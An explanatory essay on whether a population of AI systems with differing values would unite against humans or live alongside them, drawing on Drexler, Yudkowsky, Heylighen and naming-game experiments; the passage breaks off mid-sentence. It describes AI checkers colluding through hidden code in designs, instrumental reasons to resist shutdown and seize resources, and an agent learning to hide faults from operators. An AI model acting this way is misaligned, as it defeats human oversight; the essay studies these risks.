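# Would a society of AI systems with diverse values turn hostile to humans or live in symbiosis with them?

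## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI society is a population of AI systems that interact repeatedly, influence one another and may share rules or institutions. Small ones already exist. Some researchers run simulated towns of chatbots, and companies set groups of AI programs to work on a common task. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, do not yet know whether larger and more capable societies would turn against people or form a lasting relationship that benefits both. Some people hope that variety among AI systems will protect humans, while others hope that humans will be safe because AI systems have a use for them. These hopes are independent, so one could prove wrong even if the other is right.

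### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a huge body of writing well, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can also act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. It calls a system a workflow if a programmer set the steps in advance.

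A bare model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so an agent in a society needs a memory. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) built one for the twenty-five inhabitants of a small simulated town, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches their design. Each agent has a time-stamped log of everything it has perceived, done and thought. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function selects entries that are recent, important and relevant to the situation. The agent also periodically condenses the log into more general conclusions. Its personality comes from a short description of its name, age, traits and way of life, which the software includes in every prompt (the text the model receives before it answers).

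One model can therefore play every resident of a town. The copies share the same weights, but one is told that it is a cautious shopkeeper and another that it is a quarrelsome journalist. These roles make the copies differ only superficially. Diversity of values means lasting differences in what AI systems prefer or pursue, and two copies with opposite roles may still make the same choice, or the same mistake, in situations their descriptions do not cover, which researchers call correlated behaviour. Experience can make copies differ more, since their logs record different events and conclusions, but these differences last only as long as the logs do. The number of agents in a population is thus a poor guide to how many points of view it contains.

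### The argument from diversity and the argument from consensus

In *Would a democracy of artificial intelligences hold a variety of opinions?*, a 2017 post on the blog Zenpundit, Charles Cameron wrote that AIs starting from different databases will come to different conclusions. He added that if each AI had one vote, the result would favour whichever family of related databases had produced the most AIs. Cameron meant the post to start a conversation and did not develop either point, but the two points lead to opposing arguments.

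The argument from diversity runs:

1. AI systems differ in their training, their makers, their instructions and their experience.
2. Systems that differ in these ways also differ in their values.
3. The differences in values last when the systems live and work together.
4. Systems with lastingly different values will not agree to act against humans.
5. So AI society will hold mixed views, and no united front against humans will form.

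The argument from consensus runs:

1. AI systems that interact repeatedly influence one another.
2. This influence draws a population towards a shared position, even if its members began far apart.
3. Nothing in the process guarantees that the shared position is good for humans.
4. So AI society will reach some consensus, and the consensus may be hostile.

A hostile consensus, in this argument, means that enough AI systems agree to act against human interests, whether from ill will or because humans are in the way. This may take far fewer than all of them.

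The two arguments contradict each other only on whether differences persist once the systems interact. The argument from consensus concludes only that the pull towards agreement could lead a population to a friendly position as easily as to a hostile one. The argument from diversity claims more, and it relies heavily on its fourth premise, which sounds harmless. However, political parties that agree on almost nothing can still vote together on a single bill. A united front against humans would likewise need agreement on only one matter, even if its members disagreed about everything else.

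### Four questions in place of one

Much of the confusion comes from treating several questions as if an answer to one settled the rest.

- Do the values of AI systems differ at the start? A researcher can test this by giving different models the same choices. Different makers or different names do not settle it, because models from rival companies may have learned from much the same text.
- Do the differences survive interaction? A population can begin divided and end unanimous. It can also begin uniform and split, if its members' experiences diverge.
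- Do mixed views restrain a hostile minority? A friendly majority protects people only if it notices what the minority is doing, has the means to stop it and bothers to. A committed minority, a small group that never changes its position, may even pull the majority over to its side.
- Do AI systems need humans? This is a question about abilities and supplies, and values do not come into it. A hostile system may need people badly, and a friendly one may not need them at all.

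Experiments on current models provide some evidence about whether AI systems' values differ and whether those differences last, and less evidence about whether a majority restrains a minority. AI systems currently need people to make their chips, run the power stations and replace broken parts. Whether future systems could do without this help is open to argument, and experiments on today's chatbots cannot settle it.

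### Ill will, indifference and conflict

"Hostile" covers several different situations, and diversity would guard against some of them better than others.

An AI system bears ill will if it aims to harm people as an end in itself. Biology has no good parallel, since animals usually kill to feed or defend themselves. Diversity should hinder ill will more than any other kind of hostility, because ill will has to spread before a whole population can share it.

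Indifference can cause harm as a side effect. The Spanish ibex, for example, eats the same shrubs as certain weevils and swallows the weevils along with the leaves, though it isn't hostile to them. An AI system pursuing an unrelated goal might damage people's surroundings in the same way. A thousand systems with different goals could each take a little of what people depend on without agreeing on anything. So even if the argument from diversity is right that AI systems won't form a united front, people would be no safer from this kind of harm.

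In a conflict over resources, both sides want the same thing and one side's gain is the other's loss. A tall tree, for example, takes the light and rainwater that a sapling beneath it needs. Humans and AI systems might compete in this way for electricity, for land, or for control over when a system is switched off. AI systems could come into conflict with each other as readily as with people, since they would also compete with each other for electricity. According to a thesis philosophers call instrumental convergence, agents with quite different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. That might instead give them a reason to combine.

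### Symbiosis and the partner who can leave

In the 1870s the botanist Heinrich Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as the living together of unlike organisms, whether or not they benefit. Biologists now sort these relationships by their effects. In mutualism both sides benefit, as when a nearly blind shrimp digs a burrow and shares it with a goby, a small fish that warns the shrimp of danger by touching it with its tail. In commensalism one side benefits and the other is hardly affected, as when a remora rides on a shark and feeds on its leftovers. In parasitism one side benefits at the other's expense, as a louse does on a human head. When people hope for symbiosis with AI systems, they use the word in a narrower sense than de Bary's, to mean mutualism. Commensalism and parasitism remain possible too, and in each the side that benefits could be either humans or AI systems.

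Mutualists also differ in how much they need each other. In a lichen, the fungus cannot live without its partner, while the alga usually can. The partner that can live alone has less to lose if the relationship changes.

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, described machines as a new kingdom of life that would one day rule over humans as humans rule over horses and dogs. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world. If mankind died out, he wrote, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse.

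Butler's promise of kindness rests on machines depending on humans, and his text wavers about how long that would last. In one sentence he says the reproduction of machines is "always in our hands". A few lines later he grants that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own, because this would serve human interests, and that machines already produce other machines. Despite promising kindness, Butler ends the letter, as reported, by demanding that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against every machine of every sort. He adds that if anyone thinks this impossible, that only proves human servitude has already begun.

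It is hard to tell how seriously to take Butler's newspaper letter. He later worked its ideas into his novel *Erewhon*, and he told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines only showed how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. That remark is about the novel, but it is a reason not to read the newspaper letter as a forecast. Still, the conjecture that a machine that depends on humans has reason to be kind to them is a serious one, and researchers have since tested it in a formal model of evolution. Butler points out that machines would not eat us, but the kindness he imagines is otherwise like a farmer's toward his animals, including cattle and sheep.

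Biologists have observed a mutualist evolve to stop depending on its partner. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, worked with two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each strain lacked a gene for making one amino acid and lived on what the other released. Without added stress, the strains coexisted for about eighty generations. The researchers then exposed 48 populations to a lethal dose of salt and another 48 to a toxic chemical. 37 of the salt-treated populations and 41 of the others survived. In every survivor, the same strain had acquired mutations that let it make its own amino acid despite its missing gene, and the other strain, still dependent, had died out.

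An outside supply can also damage a partnership more slowly. Clover houses bacteria called rhizobia in its roots and feeds them carbon in return for nitrogen. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) took soil from Michigan plots fertilized with nitrogen for 33 years and used it to inoculate young clover that got no fertilizer. The clover's preferred partner was about a third as common in the fertilized field soil as in the untreated plots, and genes typical of poor partners had become far more frequent in the root nodules. The plants grew less well, and the scarcity of partners and their lower quality each accounted for roughly half of the loss.

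Bacteria cannot plan or sign contracts, so neither experiment predicts what machines would do. But both experiments show that a mutualism can be real, and stable while conditions hold, without being permanent. For machines, the equivalent of the mutant strain would be a system that can build and repair others like itself, and the equivalent of the fertilizer would be any cheaper source of what people now provide.

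### Complementarity and how it ends

Two sides can benefit each other without needing each other. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, brought this weaker form of mutual benefit into the discussion of computers. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with an example of need, in which a fig tree cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and the insect cannot eat without the tree. But Licklider argued for a partnership with computers because they and people are good at different things. Computers are fast and accurate but bound to their programs, while people are slow and error-prone but flexible. He tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding figures, converting them and plotting graphs. A machine could take over that preparation, while people would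 set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare cases that no program covered.

Researchers now call this complementarity, the case where humans and machines together achieve more than either alone because their abilities differ. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given task. Write L(human), L(AI) and L(team) for the average error of each; complementarity holds when

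L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

A human and an AI model complement each other only if they do better together than either would alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) warns against assuming that every pairing of a human and a model achieves this. Complementarity must have an identifiable source, such as information that only one of them has.

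Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out how the advantage can disappear. In their model, a person with private information H receives a recommendation A from an AI system and then decides. Let v be how much a piece of information could reduce the expected error if someone used it perfectly. The AI system adds v(A,H) − v(H) to what the person knows, and the person adds v(A,H) − v(A) to what the AI system knows. But people make mistakes when they combine information. A doctor may treat an AI recommendation as new evidence when it rests on test results she has already read, and so count those results twice. The team does better than either member alone (complementarity) only while both additions are larger than the error such mistakes add. As the AI system improves, the team does best for a while if human and machine knowledge overlap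 little, but never if they overlap a lot. In either case, if the AI system keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the machine ends up deciding alone.

This result covers only single decisions with an agreed measure of error, and it leaves out physical work, ownership and trade. It also depends on the human making the final decision. An AI system that did the combining itself might still benefit from what people know, but they would then be its informants rather than its partners.

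Licklider expected his partnership between people and computers to end too. He conceded that machines would do the thinking in the distant future, and expected people and computers to think together only for a "fairly long interim", which might last 10 years or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

In chess, the period when humans could improve on the programs' play was short. *Modeling the Centaur* describes the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, in which teams of a human and a program beat both the best humans and the best programs, although the programs were already stronger than any person. The human often contributed by choosing which program to trust when two of them disagreed. Then the programs became so strong that the human added nothing. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), choosing between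 programs has since become useful again because the leading ones work on quite different principles. A program now makes that choice, so the programs' different abilities still complement each other without a human's help.

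## The dispute over whether rival AI systems would unite against humans

In many predictions of AI disaster, a single system takes control of the world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls this future monotheism and contrasts it with polytheism, a long period in which many AI systems hold roughly equal power. Polytheism might be safer for humans if rival systems keep each other in check, but the rivals could also unite against humans. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology, thinks people can arrange AI systems in ways that prevent this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks such arrangements stop working once the systems become capable enough.

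### Conditions that make collusion hard

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considered how people could use superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any human expert, if they could not trust them to answer honestly. People could ask other systems to check the answers. A familiar objection is that the checkers would be no more trustworthy and would collude, or cooperate with the first system against the people they all serve. Drexler replied that collusion depends on circumstances and that designers control most of them. In a version he revised in 2022, he lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder.

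| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few need to take part | many need to take part |
| Defectors | the plot survives them | one defector ruins the plot |
| Likeness | the systems share histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | any two systems can talk freely | information passes only through a few set channels |
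| Repetition | they decide again and again and see what the others do | each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know these circumstances | they lack knowledge that matters for strategy |

A defector is a system that stops cooperating with the plot, for example by telling people about it. Repeated interaction can help sustain collusion because the systems can reward loyalty and punish betrayal later, whereas a system that decides only once faces no later punishment from its partners.

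In a bridge project, for example, one system might propose a design while five others, trained on different data, earn rewards for finding faults in it. The proposer cannot message the critics, and no system remembers earlier jobs. A dangerous flaw gets through only if all five critics keep quiet, and each would have to give up its own reward on a guess that the other four will do the same. Engineers would want most of this arrangement anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics produce better bridges. That is why Drexler calls his conditions "quite natural to implement". In his newsletter essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence.

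Drexler claims that designers can arrange AI systems in ways that prevent collusion. He has to show only that some arrangements work, so an example of AI systems colluding under a different arrangement does not refute him. But he has not shown that an AI society would stay divided if nobody designed it to. The systems he has in mind answer questions and then stop. Agents that live and work together meet repeatedly, remember what the others did and talk to whomever they like, and many of them may run on the same weights. All of this makes collusion easier. An unplanned society has many members, which makes collusion harder, but it meets few of the other conditions Drexler lists for preventing it.

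Human institutions are also vulnerable to collusion. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that the checks and balances in the US constitution work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. If senators, judges and the president could read each other's minds and make unbreakable promises, the separation of powers would do little to constrain them.

### Bargains that leave humans out

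Yudkowsky (2022) expects superintelligent systems to have roughly those abilities. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans cannot reason reliably about the systems' code and so cannot join their agreements.

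In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs tiny machines and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible. People use a second system to check the designs, and it secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. The checker examines the designer, verifies that the commitment is real and approves the designs. The two systems don't need to exchange messages, and the designer doesn't need to know that the checker wants paperclips. In his simpler version, the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two systems. A superhuman checker would notice the code and understand the offer, but a human inspector would see nothing odd.

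The example matters for Drexler's proposal because the design is the one thing that has to pass between the two systems. Cutting the other channels doesn't help if the design itself can carry an offer. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* states that AI models can already send each other secret messages, even if their developers trained them separately. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, suggests how powerful systems could avoid having to trust each other for long. They might build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or they might merge, which would leave no partner to cheat.

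Rivals have sometimes cooperated at a third party's expense. For example, European states that had fought wars with each other divided up most of Africa with little fighting between them. But the weaker party does not always fare so badly. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives the example of cats, which have trained humans to feed them, stroke them and often pay for their medical care. However, cats are treated well because humans feel affection for them, and an AI system might lack affection for humans.

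A weak point in Yudkowsky's bargain is that the checker has to verify that the designer will keep its word. *AGI Ruin* describes current AI systems as "giant inscrutable matrices". A superintelligence might be able to read such matrices, but nobody has shown that it could, let alone well enough to stake its survival on another system's promise. A system trained to deceive people might also deceive its partners. The version with hidden code is easier to verify, but the checker must still believe that the code will run as written, and every other checker must accept the same deal.

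More checkers also make the bargain harder to strike, because the designer must win over all of them, including any that care about people or doubt that the plot will work. Dividing the reward is less of a problem, since each of a thousand checkers could still get a thousandth of the universe, which is far more than nothing.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the systems are. Yudkowsky says that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so it might work before then. Drexler thinks it can keep working if designers choose the right arrangement. Neither has settled whether people could use the systems they can still keep from coordinating to prepare for those they can't.

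### Why different goals can supply the same motive

The staple-maker and the paperclip-maker can agree on a deal, but the example doesn't explain why they would want to be rid of humans. To explain that, Yudkowsky and others rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, whose usual form comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012).

1. An AI system has some final goal, G. It may be to make staples, prove theorems or cure a disease.
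2. It chooses whatever actions it expects to serve G best.
3. If someone switches the system off, it can do nothing more for G. So it has a reason to stay on.
4. If someone gives it a new goal, it will stop working for G. So it has a reason to resist the change.
5. Energy, materials and computing power would help with G, whatever G is. So it has a reason to acquire them.
6. Humans can switch the system off, change its goal and use the same resources for themselves. So it has a reason to take those powers away from them.

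Steps 3 to 6 do not depend on what G is, so a thousand systems could disagree completely about what the world should be like and still share this reason. They would not need to agree on anything else to unite against humans.

The thesis implies that each system has a reason to act against humans, but other reasons may outweigh it. A system whose goal includes human welfare would count harm to humans as a loss. A system that only has to translate a letter by this evening would gain nothing from taking over a power station. And while people still run the power stations that AI systems depend on, getting rid of people would undermine the systems' own goals. The thesis applies best to systems that have large, long-term goals and could manage without human help.

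A small calculation, which is only an illustration, shows when two such systems would join forces. Let 1 be the worth to either system of having all the resources for itself, and let h be the worth of what it gets by carrying on under human control. If the two combine against humans, they succeed with probability p and split the resources equally. If they fail, they get nothing. Joining is worthwhile for each when

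p/2 > h.

If two AI systems would split the gains from a successful plot equally, a system whose share under human control, h, is only 0.05 would gain by joining any plot whose chance of success, p, is above 10 per cent. Drexler's conditions lower p. Yudkowsky assumes that p is close to 1, because the plotters are much more capable than the people they plot against. People could also raise h by offering AI systems more. Each plotter also has to trust the other to share, and the promised half is worth less to a plotter that expects to be cheated.

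Two AI systems with exactly opposed goals would have no reason to plot together, because every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and an equal split would be worth nothing to either. But goals are rarely opposed this completely. If one system is rewarded for finding faults in another's work, their goals conflict over that work, though both may still want to stay switched on.

*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* draws a more hopeful conclusion from instrumental convergence. It argues that competent systems with many different final goals may all have reason to spread intelligence through the universe and to preserve its individuality. If so, diversity might last because it is useful. But this argument does not show that humans would survive, because a universe full of distinct machine minds would satisfy it even without people.

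### Do language models have anything to want?

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel disputes an earlier step in the reasoning above. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drive of their own. Organisms die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection has favoured those that strive to do so. Competition for scarce resources also produced the urge to dominate, which Heylighen sees in pecking orders and in the struggles of would-be Roman emperors. Language models have no such history, and if the electricity fails, they do nothing to restore it. Their goals come from their users, and developers have selected them for pleasing those users, so Heylighen expects them to be too submissive rather than rebellious.

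He also argues that an intelligent system could not be single-minded even if someone wanted it to be. He bases this on the frame problem, AI researchers' term for the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences to consider. Planning in the real world is far harder, because a paperclip-maker that set out to remove every obstacle would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, rust and burrowing rodents as well as people, and then for the ways its remedies interfere with each other.

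Organisms cope because they have many partial values, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, which direct attention to what matters and restrain one another. Heylighen says language models cope because they have absorbed the values in human writing along with the facts. Such a model would never propose feeding human flesh into the machine if asked to maximise paperclip production, he argues, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step. He thinks this removes both the motive for a machine takeover and the single-minded agent that would carry it out.

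The claim about drives is plausible for a chatbot that answers a question and then does nothing until the next one. It is much weaker for a system trained to pursue a long-term goal. The six steps above apply whether a user supplied G or the system invented it. Heylighen concedes something close to this when he describes a model that tries to save its user's job by looking for damaging information with which to blackmail the user's boss. He expects training to prevent such obvious wrongs, though he accepts that people can get around it.

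Training could even produce something that works like a drive. For example, a developer might train an agent to run a warehouse for ten simulated years and reward it according to the final profit. The agent would earn less reward in runs where the operators shut it down early. If it sometimes avoided shutdown by hiding a fault that would have alarmed them, it would earn more in those runs, and training would strengthen the habit. The agent wouldn't need to fear death for this to happen. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a process that makes successful responses more likely to recur. Whether the habit forms depends on whether the opportunity comes up in training and whether the developer notices and penalises the behaviour.

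The frame problem is not enough to support Heylighen's conclusion. Chess programs can't compute perfect play, but they have long been stronger than any human player because they search selectively and only have to play better than their opponents. Roman emperors also seized power without anticipating every possible obstacle. Similarly, an AI system would not have to list every conceivable obstacle to notice the person who can switch it off.

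Soares has a parable about plural values in the supplement, on the page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Some engineers console themselves that their AI will have complex values. It then kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that have no audience. No two puppets say the same thing, so the result is as complex as the engineers had hoped, but it is worthless. The parable isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows that a mind can have many values without human welfare being among them.

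Heylighen can reply that language models get their values from people, so human welfare would be among them. This is his best point, though it is unrelated to how many values a system has. It also depends on what the models learn from their training text. He thinks public documents rarely contain plans for murder or the overthrow of governments, but he observes that human history is full of wars, coups and poisonings, and historians and novelists have described these at length. A model that has read them can learn both that people condemn such acts and how people carry them out. Developers' later training affects which of these lessons shapes its behaviour.

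Heylighen gives good reasons to doubt that today's language models secretly pursue a single goal above everything else. He concludes that people can dismiss the danger of a takeover, but this does not follow for systems that developers train to pursue long-term goals and leave running for months.

### The chance that someone exposes a plot

Suppose that some systems do have a motive to act against humans. Drexler hopes that one of the others would give them away, and arithmetic seems to favour him. The figures here are invented for illustration. Let a plot depend on the silence of 1,000 systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the rest. The chance that none does is

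0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent. Even rather unreliable witnesses make a secret almost impossible to keep if there are enough of them.

The word "independently" carries most of the weight. Now add a 10 per cent chance that all the systems share a flaw that silences them. Perhaps they learned from the same text and none can recognise this kind of plot, or perhaps the same argument persuades all of them to keep quiet. With n systems, the chance of silence becomes

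0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99^n.

| Systems that would have to keep silent | Chance of silence if all are independent | Chance of silence with a 10 per cent risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10.004% |

Adding more systems cannot bring the last figure below 10 per cent. Once there are a thousand systems, halving the risk of a shared flaw does more good than adding a million more of the same kind. Researchers have begun to measure how similar current models are.

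The calculation also depends on people being able to act on a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what anyone would do after catching an AI system cheating. If the company that made it only retrains it until the cheating is no longer visible, the warning has achieved little.

### A hostile minority

In the illustration, all 1,000 systems knew about the plot and had to keep silent, but real plotters would tell as few as possible. If twenty systems are enough to do the harm and only those twenty know, the chance that none of them talks is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. The other 980 can't expose a plot they haven't noticed. Drexler allows for this in his list, where he notes that collusion is easier if a plot can succeed without everyone's help. Designers can require every critic to approve a bridge design, but nobody can impose that requirement on an attack on a power grid.

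A larger population also contains more possible attackers. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being both hostile and able to do great harm by itself, the chance that at least one of them is both is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Independence helped people in the earlier calculation, where one honest witness was enough, but it increases the risk to them here because one attacker can do great harm.

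So the argument from diversity also depends on enough of the other systems being willing and able to defend humans. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, relied on this assumption in an interview quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He said that most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not, so he thought it likely that a great many AI systems would likewise work to stop "the occasional bad actors".

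The comparison leaves out why humans defend each other. Some do it out of kindness, but humans also face the same dangers. Someone who releases a deadly virus threatens even people who care only about themselves. The virus would not infect an AI system, so a system indifferent to people might protect the electricity supply, which it also needs, and do nothing about the virus. If the attackers promised to leave neutral systems alone, those systems would lose nothing by staying out of the fight and could lose a lot by joining it. Neutrality is therefore a likely outcome of mixed values, and it is little better than hostility for the people under attack.

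Some AI systems may well care at least partly about people, which would give them a reason to ally with humans and with each other. Their flaws might offset one another. If two systems both wanted to keep people alive, but one wanted to make them less happy and the other wanted to make them happier than they wished to be, the two could agree to keep people alive and leave their happiness alone. Such a coalition might be stronger than its enemies, which would have less in common and might later turn on each other. But if the hostile systems won before that happened, their conflict would come too late to help humans.

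Defenders also face a harder task than attackers. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI system guarding a house cannot just wait for attacks, because an attacker might cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To be safe, the guard would have to watch and control a much larger area than the house, possibly the whole world.

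Striking first has its own dangers. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that the expectation of an AI takeover could itself start a war, since several countries have nuclear weapons and might use them to prevent it. Such a defence could kill the people it was meant to save. If friendly systems gained enough control to prevent every attack, they would hold the power that people had feared in a single dominant AI, and humans would depend on them staying friendly.

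## Experiments on how groups of language models come to agree

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already study how current language models influence one another. One of the simplest experiments uses a game that social scientists have played with human volunteers. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents choose names when no name was better than any other. *Science Advances* published the results in 2025.

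### The naming game

The agents meet in pairs, and each encounter has four steps.

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. It shows both of them the same names, for example ten letters of the alphabet, shuffled separately for each agent. Each agent chooses one without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the choices match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
4. The software adds both choices and the points to each agent's memory, which holds only the last five encounters.

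The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and doesn't mention a group. The agent has to say which name Player 1 should pick. It therefore has a reason to match its next partner, but no reason to care whether everyone ends up using the same name.

A group of four agents, A to D, shows how agreement can spread. Suppose they run on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and can choose only Q or M. Ashery and colleagues measured how this model behaves early in the game. With an empty memory it picks M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. After one successful encounter it almost always repeats the name (99.4 per cent), and after one failure it almost always switches to the name its partner used (97.3 per cent). The game might begin like this:

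| Encounter | Choices | Points for each | Likely next choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meets B | A picks Q, B picks M | −50 | A picks M, B picks Q |
| A meets C | both pick M | +100 | both keep M |
| B meets D | both pick Q | +100 | both keep Q |
| C meets D | C picks M, D picks Q | −50 | C picks Q, D picks M |

After three encounters the group has split into two camps. C and D then meet and fail. Each has now succeeded once with its own name and then failed with it, so their memories are the same except that M and Q are swapped. Both would be equally likely to switch if the model treated the letters alike, but D gives up Q 93.6 per cent of the time, while C gives up M only 84.1 per cent of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a 79 per cent chance that they swap names, a 15 per cent chance that both now use M and a 5 per cent chance that both now use Q. M therefore gains a small advantage,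 although the rules don't favour it. The advantage grows in later encounters because agents succeed more often with the more common name and then stick to it.

The main experiments used groups of 24 agents and ten names. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama-3.1, one of two older Llama models, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each of the four models, every agent in a group came to use the same name. This took no more than 15 population rounds, a unit of time adjusted for group size, except with Llama-2, the oldest model. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at about the same speed, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

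### A preference that no single agent shows

If the letters were interchangeable, each would win about equally often. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they converged on A, as expected, since single agents already preferred it. Agents with empty memories showed no significant preference between Q and M, and single Llama-3 agents picked Q slightly more often. Yet all 40 groups running on Llama-3 and all 40 running on Llama-3.1 settled on M.

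The preference comes from how the model reacts to a history of successes and failures, so it can't be detected in an agent with no history. Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. It too began without a preference and developed one by the second encounter, so instruction training is not the cause. The evidence is weaker for Claude, whose groups chose M 26 times and Q 14 times. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

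A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore miss a tendency that appears only when they interact. In this experiment, the tendency concerned a letter of the alphabet. Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should also test whether groups of agents behave in line with human values.

### How many committed agents it takes

Once a group had agreed on a name, it usually kept using that name. To test what would make a group switch, Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered the same name and no other, then made some agents always use the other name, whatever their partners did. They counted the old name as overturned when 95 per cent of recent encounters ended in a match on the new one.

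| Model | Groups that chose M when left alone | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

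In a similar experiment with human volunteers, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Claude's threshold is close to this, but those of the Llama models range from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, which is a majority. Llama-3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it even without committed agents. The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the Llama-3 groups were larger, their agents remembered only three encounters, and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

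For three of the four models, a committed minority needed fewer members to succeed if it pushed the group towards the name the group already favoured. The size of a hostile minority would therefore be a poor guide to its chances unless one also knew which way the majority leans, and testing the majority's members separately may not reveal that.

### Agreement that costs something

Unlike agreeing on a name, agreeing to harm people conflicts with an agent's training. This is the main reason not to read the thresholds in the table as the number of hostile agents that could turn an AI society against humans.

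The game's own scoring can show how much difference a cost would make. Suppose a share x of an agent's partners use M and the rest use Q. Choosing M then earns 100x − 50(1 − x) points on average, and choosing Q earns 100(1 − x) − 50x. M pays better as soon as more than half the partners use it. Now suppose that using M also costs the agent k points each time. M pays better only if

x > 1/2 + k/300.

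With k = 60, M earns an agent more points only if more than 70 per cent of its partners already use it. With k = 150 or more, M never earns more, even if everyone else uses it. This illustrative calculation assumes that agents pursue points consistently. The agents in the experiment did so only roughly. Ashery and colleagues report that some treated their partners as opponents and accepted a loss to make those partners lose points too.

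In the naming game, k is zero. Training might make k very large for an open proposal to kill people, but k could be close to zero for a habit that looks harmless to each agent, such as leaving a certain kind of detail out of reports to humans. If a group's members gained by following each other's habits, the group could settle on that habit as easily as on a letter. Researchers have also looked for conformity in simulated towns and in tests at Anthropic, where agents face choices that matter more than which letter to pick.

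Each group in the naming game ran on one model, so the experiment can't show whether differences between models would survive in a mixed group. The agents also had no opposing aims to give up. Ashery and colleagues leave groups of different models, and norms about sensitive subjects such as race and gender, to future work.

### Debates between agents with different aims

In another experiment, the models did discuss whether to put human interests first. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) planned to create three kinds of population by prompting. Fully aligned agents would pursue human welfare, partly aligned agents would pursue goals such as environmental or economic ones, and unaligned agents would pursue arbitrary goals unrelated to human values. The researchers wanted to know whether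 the agents would converge and whether any one would dominate.

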